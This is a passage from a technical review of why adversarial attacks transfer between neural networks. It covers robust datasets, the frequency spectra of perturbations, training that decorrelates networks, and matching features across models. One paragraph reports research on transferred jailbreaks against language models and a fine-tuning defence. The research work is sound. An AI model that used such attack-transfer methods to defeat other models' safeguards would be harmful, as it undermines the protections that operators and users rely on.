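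At the smaller budget, training on the robust dataset raised accuracy under attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the data matter. But adversarial training on the original images raised it to 83.2%, and at a budget of 8/255 the robust dataset's advantage disappeared.

The new network could still have had bugs, since removing non-robust features from the data would not prevent them, but bugs explain little of the lost robustness. Only 9.6% of the successful perturbations at 8/255 were bugs by the metric that Crawford and colleagues use to identify them.

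The new network had apparently learned non-robust features again. To check, the researchers used it to build a second dataset by the same procedure. The images looked like their starting images, as they do when the procedure uses an ordinary network. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the metric. The researchers' explanation is that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, so ordinary training can learn these without learning the robust features that contain them.

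Nakkiran's fragile twins suggest why selecting the training images isn't enough to determine which features a network learns. A fragile twin matches its robust feature on every image in the dataset, so ordinary training never penalises a network for learning the twin instead, but adversarial training does.

Even minor training choices affect how robust a network becomes. Li and colleagues trained networks on a robust version of CIFAR-10 with and without random flips and crops. Adding them raised accuracy on ordinary images only from 77.8% to 81.8%, but raised accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack from 8.2% to 19.5%.

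### Why robust models resemble one another

Adversarial training may also make networks of different architectures more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, tested this with the procedure used to build the robust dataset. They adjusted an image until one network gave it nearly the same representation as a chosen photograph, and then ran the adjusted image through a second network. If the second network relies on different features, its representation of the adjusted image will not match its representation of the photograph. Ordinary networks were less similar than standard measures had suggested, but similarity between architectures increased with robustness.

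*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports part of this finding. It examined which changes to an image leave a network's representation unchanged. On CIFAR-10, these changes were largely the same for adversarially trained ResNet and VGG networks. Adversarial training also made them more similar for two ResNet18s trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

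*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found clearer limits on how far robustness makes networks alike. On ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased, according to all four measures. For ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four showed a significant trend. Robust networks' predictions also matched less often on ordinary images, although they became more alike on adjusted images. The researchers traced the mismatches to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more similar. Robust networks can therefore make different predictions from similar representations.

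If robust networks have more in common, attacks should transfer more readily between them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on ImageNet in *Defense That Attacks* with four source architectures and eight larger target architectures, using ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of each. The table gives the target models' average accuracy after an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

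| Source model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even without an attack, and the ones in this study scored between about 57% and 69%. This lower accuracy can't explain why the targets' accuracy under attack fell from 48.1% to 13.2% when the source's training changed, because the targets were the same in both cases.

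The large budget is a more serious problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted attacks of this size may succeed by damaging the image in general. With a budget of 16/255, plain PGD attacks computed on a robust transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for those computed on an ordinary ResNet-50.

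They therefore reduced the budget to 4/255 and used only images that every network had classified correctly. PGD attacks transferred 5.8% of the time on average between robust classifiers of four architectures, and 2.8% of the time from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks. Robust networks are hard to fool even with direct attacks, which succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. On average, transferred attacks on robust networks succeeded about 18% as often as direct ones. For ordinary networks the figure would be about 3%, if direct attacks on them succeed as reliably as they did on ResNet-50.

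The effect of training is clearest for one target, the robust ResNet-50, where similar training mattered more for transfer than the same architecture. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled this target 0.4% of the time, while attacks from robust networks of other architectures fooled it 6.8% to 7.4% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that answer questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and changed the image encoder, using either the ordinary encoder CLIP or one of three adversarially trained (robust) encoders with the same architecture. Attacks transferred between the robust encoders 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. Attacks built against CLIP fooled the robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time.

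Both explanations of transfer fit these results. Suppose a dataset has one robust statistic and ten fragile ones, each enough to classify every image. If two ordinary networks each learned one fragile statistic at random, they would learn the same one only a tenth of the time. Adversarial training rules out all ten, so two robust networks must both use the remaining statistic. Each is harder to fool than an ordinary network, but a perturbation large enough to reverse that statistic will fool both. The similar representations that Jones and colleagues found could instead support the shared-features explanation. Wang and colleagues also report that robust classifiers are sensitive to similar pixels, but this similarity in responses is too close to transfer itself to explain it.

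### Inductive bias as a common cause

In all these experiments, differences between learners changed which statistics the models used, how they represented images, or both. The linear model in the XOR example cannot represent the product of two pixels. Contrastive and supervised learning reward different uses of the same photographs. Adversarial training penalises features that small perturbations can reverse. These are all differences in inductive bias, which is missing from both accounts' short statements of why attacks transfer.

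The data-statistics account already relies on inductive bias to explain why two models use the same statistics. A similar bias could explain why separate training runs learn similar internal features. Ilyas and colleagues come close to this view when they describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, or built-in preference, on the features a classifier learns. Jones and colleagues call it a "strong prior constraint" on the functions that different architectures can learn.

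Similar inductive biases could make shared statistics, similar representations and transfer rise together, so a correlation among them does not show whether the statistics or the representations cause transfer. Comparing ordinary with adversarially trained networks cannot separate the two accounts, because adversarial training affects both proposed causes. Comparing architectures has the same problem, since an architecture can influence both the spatial frequencies a network relies on and how it represents them.

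Inductive bias doesn't fully determine which features a model learns either. In the uncorrelated condition of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks rarely transferred between networks of the same kind that were trained on the same kind of data from different random starting weights.

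## What frequency analysis of perturbations shows

Researchers have also compared perturbations by spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and sharp edges contain high ones. If attacks on two networks produce perturbations with the same frequencies, that is only weak evidence that the networks rely on the same features, because a frequency spectrum leaves out most of what determines whether an attack transfers.

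### Splitting an image into waves

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel $X$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the coefficient of the wave with $k$ cycles across the image and $l$ cycles down it is

$$\hat X_{k,l} = (HW)^{-1/2}\,\sum_{m,n} X_{m,n}\,\exp\!\Big(-2\pi i\,\Big(\frac{kn}{W}+\frac{lm}{H}\Big)\Big)$$

The sum covers every pixel, and $X_{m,n}$ is the value in row $m$ and column $n$, counting from zero. Each coefficient is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle, called the phase, gives the position of the crests. The transform is reversible, so a researcher can filter an image by setting some coefficients to zero and transforming back. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones. Some studies instead use the discrete cosine transform, which is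 similar.

The same transform applies to a perturbation $\delta$. With the scaling above, the squared sizes of the coefficients add up to the squared length of $\delta$, so the share of its energy in a band $B$ is

$$p_B(\delta) = \frac{\sum_{(k,l)\in B}\big|\hat\delta_{k,l}\big|^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

Brightening every pixel equally puts all the energy at frequency zero, while changing a single pixel spreads it evenly over all frequencies.

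Researchers average perturbation spectra over many images to describe a network rather than a single attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gives a typical procedure. It runs 20 steps of PGD on each image, takes the size of every coefficient, averages the sizes over images and colour channels, and rescales each spectrum to the range 0 to 1. Taking sizes discards the phases, and rescaling discards the overall strength. Many studies also average over all directions at the same frequency, which discards the orientation of the waves.

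Whether a perturbation counts as high-frequency also depends on what it is compared with. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, note that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency is therefore high-frequency compared with a photograph. Most coefficients also belong to fairly high frequencies. For 32 by 32 pixel images, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured high-frequency energy with a filter that keeps a 27 by 27 block of coefficients, which is 71% of them. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would therefore score 0.71.

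*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used wavelets, which record both frequencies and where in the image they occur. It found the main changes in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. It measured change by the cosine similarity between the original and altered coefficients, which falls more easily in bands where the image has little energy. This measure can therefore rank the bands differently from a measure of the perturbation's own energy.

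### From high frequencies to the dataset

Researchers became interested in high frequencies because they can predict labels without people noticing them. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy exceeded 50% on high-pass images, in which people could see almost nothing until the researchers amplified the contrast, and 30% on low-pass images reduced to blobs of colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76% on unfiltered images. These results show that both ends of the spectrum contain useful statistics, but not that an ordinary network uses both.

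Several unsuccessful defences removed high frequencies from images on the assumption that adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary network were spread fairly evenly over the spectrum, while those for an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. The ordinary network also made many errors when the researchers added waves of almost any frequency to images, so an attacker who could use only low frequencies would still find weaknesses. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) supports this, since low-frequency attacks fooled the best ImageNet defences of the time about as easily as they fooled undefended models.

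*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared datasets by measuring how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected the output of a ResNet-18. High frequencies mattered most for CIFAR-10, and low to middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet. Adversarial training shifted sensitivity from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10, because the networks trained on the other two datasets were already more sensitive to lower frequencies.

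Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. This reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. They concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset. In the 2026 paper on diffusion models, an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than one trained on CIFAR-10, which supports this conclusion.

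*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin et al., 2023) argues that the spectrum of a perturbation also depends on the model. The researchers compared a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, one trained on low-pass-filtered images and one trained adversarially. The low-pass network scored 91.5% on filtered images and 92.0% on unfiltered ones, so it did not need high frequencies. The ordinary network scored 94.4% on unfiltered images but only 46.7% on filtered ones. When the researchers attacked all three, the perturbations for the low-pass network were concentrated in the low frequencies that its training images had retained. Those for the adversarially trained network were also mostly low-frequency.

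The low-pass network is weak evidence for an influence separate from the data, because its bias came from altered training images. The adversarially trained network is better evidence, because its training began with the same photographs as the ordinary network's. Low-frequency perturbations were no less effective. PGD reduced the low-pass network's accuracy to 0.05%.

### How convolution favours high frequencies

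Maiya and colleagues repeated their measurements with VGG-16 and found the same trends. But VGG-16 and ResNet-18 both consist mainly of small convolutional filters, so comparing them could not reveal an effect of convolution itself.

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) looked for that effect in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They started from a theorem about linear networks trained by gradient descent. Training tends towards a rule that uses few frequencies if the convolutional filters are as wide as the image, but not if the layers are fully connected. Narrow filters add a bias towards high frequencies, because a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A one-pixel filter, for example, responds equally to every frequency.

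The researchers compared several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Perturbations for networks with small convolutional filters contained more high-frequency energy than those for networks with image-wide filters. Locally connected networks, which also examine small patches but learn separate weights for each position, showed much less of this high-frequency bias, so small filters alone were not enough to produce it. Vision transformers had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18 whose training the researchers stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%.

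In a more direct test, they gave each class its own random pattern within a narrow ring of frequencies and added it to every training and test image of that class, so that the pattern predicted the class. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without an added pattern, linear networks of these kinds scored about 35% to 41%.

| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
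|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional filters | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Image-wide convolutional filters | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

A fully connected linear network can represent any rule that a linear convolutional network can, including the one that scored 98.5%. It did not learn that rule in training, so the difference comes from what each architecture tends to learn. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) reports a related result for synthetic datasets that each contained a single predictive wave. Leading convolutional networks learned the task better for some waves than for others, and plain logistic regression outperformed them.

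The data still limit this bias. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information. A later version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), measured on five datasets the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. Small filters raised this frequency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but the results again differed on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of high-frequency energy fell steadily as the filters grew from 3 pixels wide towards the full width of the image.

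The opposite experiment keeps the architecture and changes the data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained. They then measured the margin in each frequency band, which is the length of the smallest perturbation within that band that changes the predicted label. On ordinary MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. After the swap, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, so the architecture alone had not caused the original pattern. The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may also have had an effect.

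If both the data and the architecture shape the spectrum of perturbations, two networks can have similar spectra for different reasons. Two convolutional networks may both have high-frequency perturbations because of their small filters, even if they use different high-frequency patterns. Two networks trained on ImageNet may both have low-frequency perturbations because useful information is concentrated at low frequencies. The similar spectra are not enough in either case to identify a statistic or an internal feature that the networks share.

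### Same spectrum, different perturbation

Two patterns can have identical power spectra and still be orthogonal. For example, in a row of four pixels, the patterns $c = (1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $s = (0, 1, 0, -1)$ are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle. Their power spectra are identical, with all their energy at the same frequency, but their dot product is zero.

Suppose one linear model has weights $c$ and another has weights $s$. An attacker who subtracts $0.1c$ from an image lowers the first model's score by 0.2 and leaves the second's unchanged. A third model with weights $-c$ has the same spectrum as the other two, but the attack raises its score by 0.2. An attack can therefore transfer completely, not transfer, or have the opposite effect between models with identical spectra.

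The ambiguity is greater in full images, which contain many more waves. Two independent noise patterns the size of a CIFAR-10 image have the same flat spectrum on average, but their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

Different spectra are more informative. If $p_B$ and $q_B$ are the energy shares of two perturbations in band $B$, the cosine between the perturbations cannot exceed

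$$\sum_B \sqrt{p_B\,q_B}$$

Suppose one network's perturbations have 90% of their energy in the lower half of the spectrum and 10% in the upper half, while another network's have the reverse. The limit is then $2\sqrt{0.09} = 0.6$. For small attacks that follow the gradient, the transferred attack can have at most 60% of the effect of a direct one. When the spectra match, the limit is 1, so it does not restrict transfer.

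Real networks are not linear, and some may respond to a texture wherever its crests fall. Such a network could be sensitive to both the cosine and the sine. Similar-looking cues can also be made of different frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies sufficient for a network to recognise a class. For some ImageNet classes, they found sets containing about 5% of the spectrum, in both convolutional networks and transformers. When they repeated the search five times on CIFAR-10, the sets for "airplane" produced similar stripes at different orientations. A feature that responds to such stripes whatever their orientation would not have one characteristic frequency.

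The choice of attack also affects the spectrum of the perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image through the compressed code of an image generator instead of changing its pixels directly, and its perturbations were much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of attacks that work on pixels. Even with a fixed attack, the spectrum can be a poor guide to what a network relies on. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had almost no high-frequency energy, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. According to *Frame the adversary* (2026), the relation between an attack's constraint, its frequency representation and the resulting perturbation is still not fully understood.

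### Retraining and measuring transfer

A more informative experiment would change which frequencies predict the label, retrain the networks and measure whether transfer changes accordingly. Jo and Bengio did the retraining but did not test adversarial transfer. They trained 200-layer networks on ordinary and filtered versions of CIFAR-10, choosing filters that left the objects recognisable. A network trained on ordinary images had an error rate of 5.2% on ordinary test images and 23.4% on low-pass filtered ones. A network trained on low-pass images had an error rate of 6.4% on ordinary test images and 7.1% on low-pass ones. The two networks were therefore almost equally accurate on ordinary images but relied on different parts of the spectrum, which makes them good candidates for a transfer test.

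Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, did measure transfer. They trained networks on low-pass and high-pass versions of CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and exchanged attacks between these and an ordinary network. The perturbation budget was 0.03, close to 8/255. The results were similar on all three datasets:

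- **Between ordinary and low-pass networks:** attacks transferred less well in both directions as the filter became stricter.
- **From ordinary to high-pass networks:** attacks reduced accuracy to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on the ImageNet subset, almost regardless of how strict the filter was.
- **From high-pass to ordinary networks:** attacks transferred less well as the filter became stricter.

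The data-statistics account can explain the difference between the last two results. An ordinary network uses cues from much of the spectrum, so attacks on it include high-frequency changes that also mislead a high-pass network. An attack on a strict high-pass network changes only the high-frequency cues, so the ordinary network can still use its lower-frequency cues.

Bernhard and colleagues kept each filter in front of its network during the test, which weakens this interpretation. On CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter that keeps 8 by 8 of the 32 by 32 frequencies lets through a sixteenth of the energy of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies, and so a quarter of its length. Transfer to that network would fall whatever the network had learned. The corresponding high-pass filter, which removes those 64 frequencies, lets through fifteen sixteenths of the energy. Attacks from a filtered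 network on the ordinary one aren't weakened like this, because the ordinary network receives the whole perturbation. Those results are more informative, but they too have a simpler explanation, since attacks restricted to fewer frequencies have fewer ways to affect any network.

Removing the filter after training would avoid the first problem. Huang and colleagues' low-pass network would be suitable, because it remained 92% accurate on unfiltered images. Planting a pattern, as Ortega Caro and colleagues did, would give even more control, though they measured accuracy and not transfer. Their table implies the testable prediction that, when the planted pattern is high-frequency, an attack that changes it should fool networks with small convolutional filters but have little effect on fully connected ones.

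A stronger test would separate the pattern from its spectrum. One group of networks could train on images with a faint cosine wave added to one class and subtracted from the other, and a second group could train on images altered the same way with a sine wave of the same frequency. Attacks that exploit the planted waves would have the same spectrum in both groups. If transfer depends on the exact statistic, these attacks should transfer within each group but not between the groups. Transfer between the groups would suggest that the networks have internal features that respond to both waves. Transfer within a group would fit either explanation, because networks trained on the same planted wave may also develop similar features for detecting it.

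## Observations that could separate the two accounts

Training that gives two networks a common statistic also tends to give them similar internals. This is a problem for almost every experiment described so far, as it is for the proposed test with planted waves. To separate the accounts, researchers must either find perturbations that only one account can explain or vary the statistics and the internals independently.

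### Perturbations that transfer without teaching

Researchers could compute targeted perturbations on a source network, choosing the target classes at random, and sort them by whether a separately trained network assigns the perturbed image to the target class. They could then repeat the relabelled-data experiment on each group.

| | New network learns the ordinary classes | New network learns nothing useful |
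|---|---|---|
| **Perturbations fool the target** | Fits both accounts | Favours shared features |
| **Perturbations do not fool the target** | The target ignores an available statistic | The source has a quirk of its own |

The data-statistics account predicts that perturbations will rarely transfer if a new network can learn nothing useful from them. Under the shared-features account, such perturbations can transfer whenever two networks have the same interference. For example, evidence for class 3 pushed the small network P towards class 1. That evidence would mislead any network with P's arrangement of features, but a new network trained on it would learn only a false rule.

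Finding perturbations that models can learn from but that do not transfer would show that common statistics are not enough for transfer, because a target model may not use every statistic in its training data. Engstrom and colleagues already accept this, so the result would count only against the simplest version of their account. Models can probably learn from many ordinary perturbations that also transfer, but this would not separate the two accounts, because *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also predicts that models can learn from relabelled images.

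A new network that resembles the source internally may do well because it responds to strange patterns as the source does, rather than because those patterns occur in ordinary photographs. Nakkiran's fragile twins are an example, since a similar network could learn the same twin. Success by a learner that works differently, such as a classifier based on fixed edge histograms, is stronger evidence that the patterns occur in ordinary photographs.

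A failure to learn from the perturbations is stronger evidence that they carry no useful statistic when the learner resembles the source model. A linear classifier will never learn the XOR cue, however clearly the images contain it. So if perturbations transfer, researchers should conclude that they carry no useful statistic only when learners that resemble the source and learners that differ from it both fail. Both should first pass a check on a planted pattern of the same strength. The threshold for success should be above chance, because leaked robust features alone can give about 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

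Nakkiran's bugs are one supply of perturbations that do not transfer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, gave the attacker more control. Their attack maximises

$$\sum_{f \in A} \lambda_f\, L(f, x, y) \;-\; \sum_{g \in P} \lambda_g\, L(g, x, y)$$

where $A$ is a set of networks to fool, $P$ is a set of networks to protect, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. On CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks on a ResNet50 also fooled a VGG16 74.8% of the time. Protecting the VGG16 cut this to 1.2%, while success on the ResNet50 stayed at 99.6%.

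The same formula could produce perturbations that might transfer between models without teaching a new model anything. Researchers could put several ResNets in $A$ and several other architectures in $P$, then test the perturbations on a ResNet they had left out. If the perturbations fooled it but even a new ResNet learned nothing from them, the ResNets would share a quirk with no predictive value. However, as with Nakkiran's loss, the images may contain extra evidence for the correct class.

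Sorting ordinary perturbations by whether they transfer avoids this drawback, and Wang and colleagues found that the sorted groups differ. They trained classifiers to predict from a perturbation alone whether it would fool both of two networks, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four outcomes were equally common, and the classifiers were right 91% to 92% of the time. However, the perturbations that transfer may simply be the ones that push an image furthest or that were applied to images already close to a decision boundary. The groups should therefore match in the source network's confidence and in how easily the target network's prediction changes.

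### Same data, different internals

Another approach is to train two networks to equal accuracy on the same data while forcing their internal features to differ. Adversarial transfer between them should persist if it depends only on shared statistics, but decrease if it depends on shared features.

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with pairs of networks trained side by side on MNIST. They first pushed the two networks' weights apart by various distances. The distance had no relation to transfer, and the features in a late layer remained almost perfectly correlated. The researchers therefore penalised the correlation itself. For each batch of images, they used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that this regression explains, and the penalty is approximately

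$$-\log(1 - R^2)$$

This penalty falls only if the two networks encode partly different information. Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons does not lower it, because the regression can undo either change.

When Wiedeman and Wang reduced each network's features to their main direction of variation, $R^2$ was 0.991 for an ordinary pair and 0.605 for a pair trained with the penalty. The penalty changed average accuracy little, from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. FGSM and PGD attacks with budgets from 0.05 to 0.2 transferred considerably less often between the decorrelated networks, although the difference shrank at larger budgets. The paper plots these transfer rates but doesn't give exact figures.

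The shared-features account predicts this fall in transfer, but the penalty may also have changed which statistics the networks used. If both networks classify by colour, each one's colour features predict the other's, which keeps $R^2$ high. One network could lower $R^2$ without losing accuracy by switching to shape, and both accounts would then predict less transfer. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that decorrelation diversifies the non-robust features that the networks learn. An $R^2$ of 0.605 corresponds to a correlation of 0.78, so the main features were still fairly similar.

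Another experiment in the paper comes closer to holding the information fixed. The researchers built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, with two decorrelated paths through its narrowest part. Both paths had to reconstruct the whole image, so neither could ignore colour or shape. Attacks aimed at both paths at once sometimes corrupted one reconstruction and left the other readable. When each path had more separate layers, at least one reconstruction was more likely to be classified correctly. However, the paths could still discard different details during compression, so they may not have preserved the same fragile statistics.

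Training a network to differ internally from another also changes its behaviour on unaltered images. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 while penalising similarity to an existing one at a chosen layer. With the penalty at one intermediate layer, the new network's accuracy fell slightly, from 94.7% to 94.4%, but the two networks' chance-corrected agreement about which images they got wrong fell from 52.0% to 45.4%. The new network may therefore have been using different cues, though Wald and colleagues leave open which features it learned.

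The separation was also local, with early and late layers staying more similar than the layers near the penalty. The networks could therefore have computed different things in the middle layers and similar things afterwards. Klause and Bunzel found a comparable pattern without any penalty, with similarity highest in early layers and rising again in some final layers. Researchers who penalize similarity at one layer should therefore measure it at every layer.

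A cleaner experiment would use training images with only one usable cue, such as a planted frequency band, so that two accurate networks would both have to use it. Researchers could then reduce the correlation between the networks' internal features and confirm that both still followed the cue on images where it conflicted with the objects shown. If adversarial transfer still fell, shared statistics would not be enough to explain it.

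Networks can classify photographs accurately and still have different weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, trained sets of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and penalised them whenever an attack on one raised the loss of another. Four such networks averaged 94.0% accuracy on ordinary images. PGD with a budget of 0.031 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero, while the other three still classified 88.8% to 95.8% of the altered images correctly. Because the penalty directly targeted transfer, the result does not show whether the networks differed in the statistics they used or in their internals. Training on relabelled copies of their adversarial images would help to determine which.

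Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried penalising only the cosine between the networks' gradients. In a set of three networks, accuracy on transferred attacks was 21%, compared with 96.2% when they used both penalties. So gradients that point in different directions at the original image are not enough to prevent transfer.

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to represent harmful requests less like another model does. Transferred jailbreaks then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on all five models they tested, and the largest drop was from 36%. But the training also pushed the models towards refusing, and attacks computed directly on the defended models became less successful in 21 of 25 cases. Those attacks involve no transfer, so some of the protection must come from greater general resistance. Similarity also did not track transfer consistently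 before the fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of +0.91 within model families and −0.34 across them.

An easier test could use existing networks. In the paired condition of Stevinson and colleagues, the average transfer rate was 33%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. All the networks learned from the same distribution, so differences in the data cannot explain that spread. If shared arrangements cause transfer, the pairs with the most similar arrangements should have the highest rates. A correlation within the condition would not prove causation, but it would avoid the main confounding factor in the comparison between conditions.

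### Disabling a matched feature

A more precise test would be to find one internal feature that the source and target models share, disable it in the target, and measure how much transfer falls.

Finding matched features requires a dictionary that covers both networks, such as a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built a similar dictionary for three vision models trained in different ways (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT). At each training step, the method encodes one model's activations as a short list of active features and uses that list to reconstruct the activations of all three. Each feature $k$ therefore gets a separate direction $d_k$ in each model.

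Deleting a feature entirely could damage the target and produce errors that have nothing to do with the attack. It would be safer to undo only the change that the perturbation made. If $h(x')$ is the target's activation on the altered image and $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, researchers could replace $h(x')$ with

$$h(x') - \big[z_k(x') - z_k(x)\big]\,d_k$$

Researchers can reset the matched features without changing the target's behaviour on ordinary images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that targeted attacks transfer 40% of the time, 25% after researchers reset a group of matched features, and 37% after they instead reset an equally large control group of features found only in the target. Resetting the matched features would then reduce transfer by 15 percentage points, 12 more than resetting the control group.

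The control features need to be chosen carefully because the data-statistics account also predicts that resetting features can reduce transfer. A target model can respond to a dataset statistic only through its internal variables, so resetting the right variable will block the attack whether or not the source model has a matching one. If the matched and control features are equally active and equally predictive of the label, the shared-features account predicts that resetting the matched features will reduce transfer more, while the data-statistics account predicts no difference.

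Matching can also fail. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how reliable it is in the easiest case, with both dictionaries describing the same network. Li trained five sparse autoencoders from different random seeds on one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP and paired the features whose directions agreed best. Removing a feature changes the network's output by some amount $\delta$, and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$. A pair passed if

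$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

with the sums taken over a set of images. A match whose removal had the same effect at half the strength would just pass. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

Similar directions were not enough. In one DINOv2 layer, 208 of the 512 most closely matched pairs failed. Two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Li could predict most outcomes from what the two features added to the layer, using the error

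$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.98$ and $\rho = 0.7$, for example, the error is 0.63, well above the limit, although the directions are almost identical.

Li did not test adversarial images, but the frequent failure of matches within one network affects how such tests should be interpreted. If disabling a feature matched across two networks reduced transfer only slightly, that would be weak evidence against shared features. Researchers should first run the same procedure with two dictionaries for the same target to learn how large an effect the method can detect.

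Joint dictionaries, such as crosscoders, make a different error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that crosscoders are biased against finding features that only one model has. A modified crosscoder found more of these features in artificial data but also marked some shared features as exclusive. The bias puts unmatched features in the matched group, and the mislabeling puts matched features in the control group. Both errors make the two groups look more alike and hide any real difference between them.

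*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that successful attacks from ordinary networks barely changed most of the target's individual features. It attributes this to the networks' features overlapping only slightly, or to an overlap among a few very vulnerable ones. If so, disabling a handful of features should remove most of the transfer, and disabling a random sample should do almost nothing. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in language models, adversarial text computed on different source models activated overlapping sets of sparse features, with an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random text. This overlap alone does not show that those features cause the transfer.

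### A worked mediation example

Suppose researchers could build pairs of networks covering all four combinations of dataset statistic (same or different) and internal features (similar or dissimilar). The upper part of the table gives invented targeted transfer rates for four possible outcomes.

| | Statistics matter | Internals matter | Both are needed | Each helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same statistic, similar internals | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
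| Same statistic, dissimilar internals | 58% | 8% | 10% | 35% |
| Different statistic, similar internals | 6% | 55% | 9% | 30% |
| Different statistic, dissimilar internals | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| *Total effect of sharing the statistic (points)* | 54.6 | 39.8 | 49.2 | 47.5 |
| *Direct effect (points)* | 53.2 | 3.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| *Effect through internals (points)* | 1.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 17.5 |

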